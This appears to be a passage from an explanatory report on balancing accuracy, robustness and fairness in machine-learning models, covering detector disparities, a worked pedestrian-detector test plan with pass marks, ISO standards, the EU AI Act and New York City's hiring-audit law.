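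On CIFAR-10, protecting the weakest class lowered average clean accuracy by 1.5 points. On images of house numbers, all three figures improved, so the conflict there came from the original training method.

*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a significant improvement from balancing the mistakes a model makes on images of a class against those where it wrongly assigns other images to that class. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory.

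The same classes are weak in many models. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored each class in 22 robust models by how far the model's confidence in the right label exceeds its confidence in any other. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. They also found that more robust models tend to have wider gaps between class scores.

That finding depends on measuring the gap between classes as a difference. A weak model can have a small difference because it scores poorly on every class. One of the weakest models scored 0.047 on its worst class and 0.158 on its best, while one of the strongest scored 0.335 and 0.654. The stronger model has the larger difference, but its worst-class score is about seven times as high, and the ratio between its best and worst classes is smaller. Across the models, the study's own measure of relative inequality tends to fall as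 robustness rises.

### Poor light and demographic groups

Natural variation can also affect some people more than others. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), Samuel Dooley, Tom Goldstein and John Dickerson tested services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google that find faces in photographs without identifying anyone. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severity levels to 66,662 photographs, producing about five million altered versions. They then compared each service's output for each altered photograph with its output for the original.

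The services generally made more errors on corrupted photographs of people who were older, looked masculine or had darker skin, and on photographs taken in dim light. *Gender Shades* had found the most errors for darker-skinned women when programs guessed a person's sex. A group with more errors than others on one task may therefore have fewer on another, even when both tasks involve faces. The comparison with the original photograph also leaves out some failures, because a face that the service misses both times doesn't count as a new error.

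Pedestrian detectors have similar problems. Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues added age, gender and skin-tone labels to 8,311 street images and tested eight detectors. In the first version of their study (2023), the detectors missed children more often than adults, by 19.67 percentage points, and people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin, by 7.52 points. The skin-tone gap grew when brightness or contrast was low. The later version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, puts the age gap at 20.14 points and reports significant gender differences at night. It also found driving conditions in which the detectors were both fairer and more accurate, so the two goals did not always conflict.

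An ordinary robustness test and an ordinary fairness test can both miss a problem that occurs only for one group in one condition. Suppose a detector finds these shares of pedestrians (the numbers are invented):

| | Daylight | Poor light |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 97% | 93% |
| Darker skin | 96% | 70% |

In poor light, the detector misses 30% of people with darker skin and 7% of people with lighter skin, yet it could pass separate tests for robustness and fairness. If 90% of the people in the test images have lighter skin, the overall detection rate falls from 96.9% in daylight to 90.7% in poor light, so the detector would pass a robustness test that allows a ten-point drop. If 90% of each group's images show daylight, the detector finds 96.6% of the people with lighter skin and 93.4% of those with darker skin, so it would pass a fairness test that allows a five-point gap.

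The 23-point gap between the groups appears only when they are compared in poor light, because the robustness test averages over the groups and the fairness test averages over the lighting.

### Fairness and accuracy

Whether fairness must reduce accuracy depends on the definition of fairness. Suppose two equally large groups apply for loans, and 50% of one group and 20% of the other would repay. A perfect model accepts exactly the applicants who would repay, so it violates demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates. If a model instead accepts 35% of each group, it must wrongly reject at least 15% of the first group and wrongly accept at least 15% of the second. Any other equal rate gives at least as many errors in total, so no model that satisfies demographic parity can be more than 85% accurate here.

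Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare error rates across groups, so a perfectly accurate model satisfies both. A real model may lose accuracy by meeting them. For example, if its data are more informative about one group, it may have to make extra mistakes on that group to match the other's error rates. Better data could reduce this loss.

Many models are also less accurate and less fair than they could be, so a team can improve both. *FairRF* (d'Alosio and Moussa, 2026) searches for such improvements in random forests, not deep networks. It looks for good combinations of a forest's settings (such as the number and depth of its trees) and the share of training records in which to reverse the sensitive attribute, for example from "female" to "male".

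The search starts with 50 random combinations and improves them over 25 generations. It scores each one by accuracy and by the gap in acceptance rates between two groups. It then returns the Pareto front, the combinations that no other beats on both scores. A lender could choose a fairer or a more accurate model from this list.

The study compared FairRF with ordinary models on eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The table shows five of these combinations and the average of all eight. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the gap in percentage points.

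| | FairRF | Ordinary random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census, sex | 85.6% / 16.4 | 84.1% / 19.1 | 84.6% / 18.8 |
| German credit, age | 75.6% / 5.8 | 75.4% / 12.8 | 74.8% / 20.2 |
| COMPAS, sex | 66.8% / 8.8 | 64.9% / 17.0 | 67.3% / 26.5 |
| Bank marketing, age | 90.1% / 18.3 | 90.2% / 19.6 | 89.9% / 20.1 |
| Medical spending, race | 85.8% / 6.6 | 85.9% / 9.4 | 86.5% / 11.3 |
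| Average of all eight | 78.9% / 10.4 | 78.1% / 13.7 | 78.7% / 16.9 |

On average, FairRF's gap was 39% smaller than logistic regression's and 24% smaller than the ordinary forest's, with no loss of accuracy. d'Alosio and Moussa report the first figure as a 63% improvement because they divide the difference by FairRF's gap. The results were more mixed against methods designed to reduce bias. An older method that reweights the training data had the smallest gap in acceptance rates.

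FairRF's figures are averages over the whole Pareto front, so they don't show the trade-off that remains between its solutions. The study also reports lower recall (the share of true cases that a model finds) for FairRF than for ordinary models, and treats this as a possible effect of making the model fairer. At least part of the drop may instead come from a different way of averaging. The ordinary models' recall equals their accuracy in every row, which happens when recall is averaged in proportion to class size, but FairRF's recall differs from its accuracy.

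A smaller group gap may also come with more individual discrimination. If FairRF reverses everyone's sex in the training records, the model learns to treat each sex as it would otherwise have treated the other. This can bring their acceptance rates closer, but the decision still depends on sex. The study measures only group fairness, so it doesn't show how often changing one person's sex would change the decision.

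The choice of test data can make a method look fairer than it is. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared traditional methods for reducing bias with methods that put selected examples in a language model's prompt. The traditional methods were on average 11.1% more accurate and did better on every fairness measure. Earlier studies had favoured language models partly because they used balanced test sets, with equal numbers from each group and with each label. Switching to balanced test sets improved the language models' fairness scores by 36.2% to 138.4%.

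### Scoring all three on the same items

Conflicts between accuracy, robustness and fairness are hard to see when studies measure them on different data. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (2022), by Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, measured all three on the same questions where possible. It covered 30 language models and 16 main sets of tasks.

To test robustness, HELM altered each question with changes such as typing errors, extra spaces and different capital letters. To test fairness, it rewrote the question in African American English or changed names and words that indicate a person's race or gender. In both cases it scored the model by its worst result among the original and altered versions.

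Models that scored well on accuracy generally scored well on robustness and fairness too, partly because the method doesn't allow either of those scores to exceed accuracy. The drop from one score to another is more informative. On questions about stories, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia had one of the highest accuracy scores, 72.6%, but its robustness score was only 38.9%.

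Reporting accuracy, robustness and fairness scores together still leaves out how much the failures overlap. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its robustness and fairness scores are both 70%. If the same ten questions cause both drops, 70 questions are still answered correctly after each change on its own, but if different questions cause each drop, only 60 are. HELM scores the two kinds of change separately, so neither count covers a question in African American English that also contains a typing error.

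The fairness score also doesn't show which group a model does worse on. A model that fails ten questions only when they mention women gets the same score as one that fails five only when they mention women and another five only when they mention men. Testers can recover both this information and the overlap if they keep the result for every version of every question.

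## How do the objectives become a test plan with pass marks?

A test plan sets out what a team will test, how it will test it and which results it will accept. A pass mark is the result a model must achieve, such as missing at most 91 of 1,825 pedestrians. The team should decide both before it sees any results.

### Eight decisions

Planning starts with assessing whom the model could harm, how badly and in what circumstances. The table shows the decisions that follow for an invented example, a model that detects pedestrians in images from a car's camera. All the numbers are illustrative.

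| Decision | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | City streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in clear weather or rain. No snow or fog. |
| People affected | Pedestrians of any age and skin tone, and people in this car and the one behind |
| Harm of each error | The car may hit a pedestrian it misses. A false detection may cause needless braking and a rear-end collision. |
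| Allowed changes | Rain and darkness, alone and together. For attacks, a printed pattern of up to 30 × 30 cm on a pedestrian's clothing. |
| Measure | Share of pedestrians the detector has not reported by the time they are 40 metres away |
| Threshold | A true miss rate below 6% in every combination of condition and group |
| Sample | 1,825 independent pedestrians per combination |
| Action on failure | The car does not drive itself in that condition until a new version passes on new data |

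The measure is based on the failure that could cause harm, which is not detecting a person until the car is too close to stop. Missing them in a single image rarely matters, because the camera takes many images a second. A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop within 40 metres on a wet road.

The plan also needs a limit on false detections, because a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere would never miss one. Suppose the limit is one needless emergency stop per 1,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours of driving without such a stop would show with 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit.

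### Sixteen cells

The four conditions are clear day, rainy day, clear night and rainy night. The plan divides pedestrians into children and adults, and into people with lighter and darker skin, because real detectors have missed children and darker-skinned people more often. Four conditions, two age groups and two skin-tone groups make 16 cells. Each cell needs 1,825 labelled cases to estimate a miss rate of 5% to within one percentage point, so the team needs 29,200 in total. Each further two-way division, such as whether the person uses a wheelchair, doubles that number.

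The pass mark has to be stricter than the 6% limit because a detector whose true miss rate is above the limit can score below it by chance. If the detector misses 91 of the 1,825 people in a cell, its measured miss rate is 5.0% and the top of the 95% interval is just under 6%. With 92 misses, the top of the interval is just over 6%. To pass, the detector can therefore miss at most 91 people per cell.

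A detector whose true miss rate is 6% in even one cell has less than a 5% chance of passing. The team doesn't need to correct for making many comparisons. That correction guards against false alarms, and here a bad detector can pass the test only if it passes by chance in the cell where it is bad. However, requiring a pass in every cell makes good detectors more likely to fail. One with a true miss rate of 5% in every cell would pass each cell about half the time and almost never pass all 16. To have a better than 90% chance of passing them all, it needs a true miss rate of about 3.8%.

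The 6% limit still allows large differences between groups. A detector could miss 1% of adults and 5% of children and still pass. If the team also wants to limit the gap within each condition to three points, the measured gap must be no more than about 1.6 points, because the difference between two such cells has a margin of about 1.4 points.

### Half the cells

The team can halve the cost by testing only eight cells, chosen so that every pair of factors still occurs:

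| | Child, lighter skin | Child, darker skin | Adult, lighter skin | Adult, darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | – | Tested | Tested | – |
| Rainy day | Tested | – | – | Tested |
| Clear night | – | Tested | Tested | – |
| Rainy night | Tested | – | – | Tested |

Every condition occurs with both age groups and both skin tones, and every age group occurs with both skin tones, which takes 14,600 cases. If the detector misses darker-skinned people of any age on rainy nights, the problem will show up in the bottom right cell, but a problem limited to darker-skinned children on rainy nights won't show up in any cell because it depends on three factors at once.

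The smaller plan also makes it harder to find causes. Suppose the detector misses 4% of the lighter-skinned children and 12% of the darker-skinned adults on rainy nights. Skin tone could explain the difference, but so could the adults' dark clothing, and the team has no other rainy-night cells to compare. Eight cells are adequate for a first round, but I would expect a cautious team to test at least the missing night-time cells before release, because problems are most likely there.

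### A separate rule for attacks

None of these cells covers a person whose clothing carries an adversarial pattern. Somebody might wear one to hide from surveillance cameras and also go undetected by cars. Under the plan's threat model, whoever designed the pattern had the detector's weights.

For this test, the team randomly selects 1,000 pedestrians that the detector normally finds and runs several attacks on each, including one that testers have spent, say, 20 working days adapting to this detector. A pedestrian counts as hidden if any attack succeeds. The detector passes if the attacks hide at most 100 of the 1,000. The testers then print the strongest patterns and photograph people wearing them. If anyone later finds an attack that hides more than 100, the detector loses its pass.

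The 10% limit is looser than the 6% for ordinary pedestrians, but the two measure different things. The 6% is the rate the team expects on the road, while the 10% describes how well the detector withstands a certain amount of effort. How strict the 10% limit should be depends on how likely such patterns are and whether the car also has radar.

### Why not one score?

A manager may want a single number, such as the average miss rate across all 16 cells. If the detector's miss rate is 2% in fifteen cells and 30% in the last (darker-skinned children on rainy nights), the average is 3.75%, well below 6%.

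Mixing in the adversarial result makes this worse. The table gives ordinary pedestrians a weight of 90% and attacked ones 10%:

| | Ordinary pedestrians found | Attacked pedestrians found | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 99% | 20% | 91.1% |
| Detector B | 91% | 92% | 91.1% |

B's second figure can be higher than its first because the attack test uses only pedestrians the detector normally finds. Although the scores are equal, A is nearly useless against attacks and fails the attack rule, though it can pass the rule for ordinary pedestrians. B passes the attack rule but misses too many people on an ordinary day to pass the other. No choice of weights fixes this, because a good result in daylight doesn't help the person the car hits at night. The team should require a pass on every rule and report the results side by side.

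### What the international standards ask for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary standards that laws and contracts can refer to. Their specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, applies an existing series on software testing to AI (ISO, 2025). In its risk-based approach, testers identify the risks of a system and its development, then select tests that suit those risks. The final draft has chapters on data quality testing, model testing, measures of test coverage and an example risk assessment (ISO, 2025). ISO's abstract mentions no pass marks.

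The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 (2023) deals with formal methods, such as the proofs that verifiers produce, and Part 3 with statistical methods. The draft of Part 3 that ISO (2025) circulated in December 2025 is close to the plan above. It requires developers to describe the domain in which the system will operate and the perturbations it should withstand, including their intensity. They must test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. They must evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold, so a system cannot pass on its average alone.

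The draft doesn't supply the thresholds, so developers set them before the assessment. They base them on the task, the context and accepted good practice, and justify them in writing. Depending on the method, a threshold may limit the drop in performance, the share of failed test cases or the estimated probability of a failure.

The draft has two weaknesses. It counts a system as robust if the measured drop is below the threshold, with no allowance for sampling error. With a limit of 6%, a detector measured at 5.9% would pass, although its true figure could easily be higher. The guidance on adversarial robustness is only two sentences long, and it lists the one-step Fast Gradient Sign Method beside projected gradient descent. A developer could follow this guidance using only the one-step method and pass a network that fails under stronger attacks.

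### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires testing of systems it classes as high-risk, including software for hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement. *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their life. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. They must also take measures against adversarial inputs "where appropriate".

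The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases, and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The test data must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Neither article names a fairness measure or gives a number for any of the three objectives.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness. The yes-or-no checks that Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, proposes in *Article 15* show a practical difficulty. A developer could pass them by documenting the system's error rates and completing robustness test reports, even if the results were terrible.

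Technical standards are meant to specify these duties in more detail, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, cites the delay as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Cars have their own approval rules, so Articles 10 and 15 would not apply directly to the pedestrian detector.

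The same amendment makes group comparisons easier by widening an exception that lets organizations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The exception, previously limited to developers of high-risk systems, now also covers organizations that use those systems, as well as developers and users of other AI. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

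### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required a particular fairness test since July 2023. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the required statistic, the impact ratio:

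impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%. The women's impact ratio, which expresses demographic parity as a ratio, is 0.7.

Under the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so the women's ratio of 0.7 would fail. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and the city's law doesn't set a threshold. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 still complies if it has the audit done, publishes the summary and gives candidates the required notices.

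When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, 14 men and 6 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43.

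Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex together. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found 13 audit reports, and 96% of the ratios in them were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because one report can contain dozens of ratios, and it counts toward the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

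The audits had serious gaps:

- In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing. If all the missing people belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If they resembled the applicants with known details, the figure would be 28%.
- An auditor may pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains none of its own applicants.
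- Some audits used artificial test data, and at least one generated the applicants' scores with a random number function.
- In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which the definition makes impossible.

One auditor passed tools on various criteria even when most applicants' details were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

It is hard to tell how many employers break the law. Audits were found for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, but Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law covers a tool only if it plays a predominant role in the decision. An employer can conclude that its managers play that role instead and publish no audit.

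The city has not checked closely either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits under the law.

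### Who sets the numbers

| Document | What it asks for | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Tests chosen according to risk | None in the abstract |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Thresholds set and justified before the test | The developer sets it |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Representative data, examined for bias | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, with declared accuracy | None |
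| New York City, Local Law 144 | A yearly audit with published impact ratios | None |
| US four-fifths rule | Similar selection rates across groups | 0.8, as a rule of thumb |

Only the four-fifths rule contains a number for the result itself, and it isn't a legal standard for discrimination.

### What practitioners do

Because so much is left to developers, their habits matter. De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people, including nine data scientists and only four testers, at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. The interviewees worked on four AI projects: a sign-language translator, predictive models for the energy industry, language models for education, and face recognition.

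The practitioners tested whether the software worked for different kinds of people, whether the model gave consistent answers to unfamiliar inputs, and whether the training data were balanced. One team showed its system people with different skin tones and watched how it responded. To do this they mostly used methods they had worked out for themselves:

- They ran repeated rounds of tests and adjusted the model after each one, often with feedback from users.
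- They altered images, for example by changing people's shirts or the lighting, and generated artificial data for groups with few examples.
- They calculated standard measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and compared versions on different groups of users.
- They used generative models to fill gaps in the data and look for patterns of exclusion.

The data scientists and programmers who built the models did most of this testing. Several people admitted they had not tested large changes in conditions, such as lighting. Nobody quoted in the study mentions a pass mark, although the interviewers didn't ask about one directly.

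Five things held the teams back: poor or unrepresentative data, lack of time, a shortage of suitable tools and measures, gaps in their knowledge, and models whose behaviour they could not explain. One person described "a great pressure to deliver quick results". Research has not helped them much so far. Nepomuceno and Petrillo found little collaboration with industry in the fairness studies they reviewed, and rated most solutions as far from ready for industrial use.

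The interviews covered only one company, which can't represent an industry, and lasted only 15 to 25 minutes each. A language model made the first selection of relevant passages, and the researchers checked a fifth of these against the transcripts. Still, short deadlines and missing data are common, so other companies probably face them too.

### Should the law fix the thresholds?

With a fixed threshold, these teams would not have had to argue for a limit against a deadline. A fixed threshold also makes results comparable. If one maker's detector passed with a limit of 6% and another's with a limit of 15%, a buyer learns very little from knowing that both passed. A regulator can also enforce a fixed threshold. New York's inspectors can penalize a missing audit, but under this law they can do nothing about a bad result in a published one.

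The main objection is that the right pass mark depends on the task. Under the four-fifths rule, the pedestrian detector could find 97% of adults and 78% of children and still pass, with a ratio of 0.804, even though it would miss children about seven times as often as adults. In hiring, the same ratio might or might not reflect a real difference in relevant experience, and an auditor can't tell which from the ratio alone.

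Fixed thresholds also invite gaming. Gerchick and colleagues cite the worry that auditors will choose whichever data or model gives the best figures. Companies can also shift decisions to a stage that nobody measures. Suppose a tool lets through 95% of one group and 80% of another, and managers then make the real selection by hand. The tool passes with a ratio of 0.84, although it rejects the second group four times as often.

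A threshold also needs a rule about sample size. If a tool selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio of 0.7 fails, but chance could easily explain the difference. With 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio of 0.82 passes, although the difference is almost certainly real.

Fixed thresholds seem most useful where many products do the same job in similar conditions, as pedestrian detectors do. Hiring tools vary too much for one threshold to suit them all, so the law could instead fix the measure, the data source and the sample size, and require each company to publish its own threshold before the test. Companies could still choose lax thresholds, but these would be public. The ISO draft already requires developers to set the threshold before the test and justify it, though only in their documentation.

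### Monitoring after release

A model that passed its tests can start to fail when the conditions it is used in change, even if nobody has modified it. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 therefore requires developers to collect data from actual use regularly and test the model against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If a model keeps learning after release, they must test each update on both the new data and the old. The AI Act also requires a monitoring plan for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this plan, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

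To test the pedestrian detector, the team has to sample the raw camera footage at random and pay people to label it, because the detector's log doesn't include the people it missed. The team also needs extra footage from rainy nights, because a random sample would contain too little of it.

Suppose the team labels 200 pedestrians per cell each month, or 3,200 in total, and investigates any cell with 15 or more misses. If the true miss rate is 4%, each cell has about a 1.5% chance of a false alarm each month, so the 16 cells together produce about one every four months. If the rate in a cell doubles to 8%, the team has a nearly two-thirds chance of noticing in the first month and about an 87% chance of noticing within two. Smaller samples would cost less to label, but people would be at risk for longer before the team noticed the increase.

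The team can track some warning signs without labels, such as how dark or wet the scenes are and how often a pedestrian disappears from one image and reappears in the next. These signs take little time and money to track, but they can't show whether the detector has become worse for one group, and they miss anyone it never detects.

Repeating the group checks over the years may also raise a legal problem in the EU. Organizations that use the exception for sensitive data must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. A later check may therefore need new group labels and a new justification for collecting them.

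The plan should specify what the company will do after an alarm, as it does for a failed test before release. For this detector, the company would switch off self-driving in the affected condition while it labels more footage from that cell. If the larger sample confirms the problem, self-driving would stay off in that condition until a new version passes.
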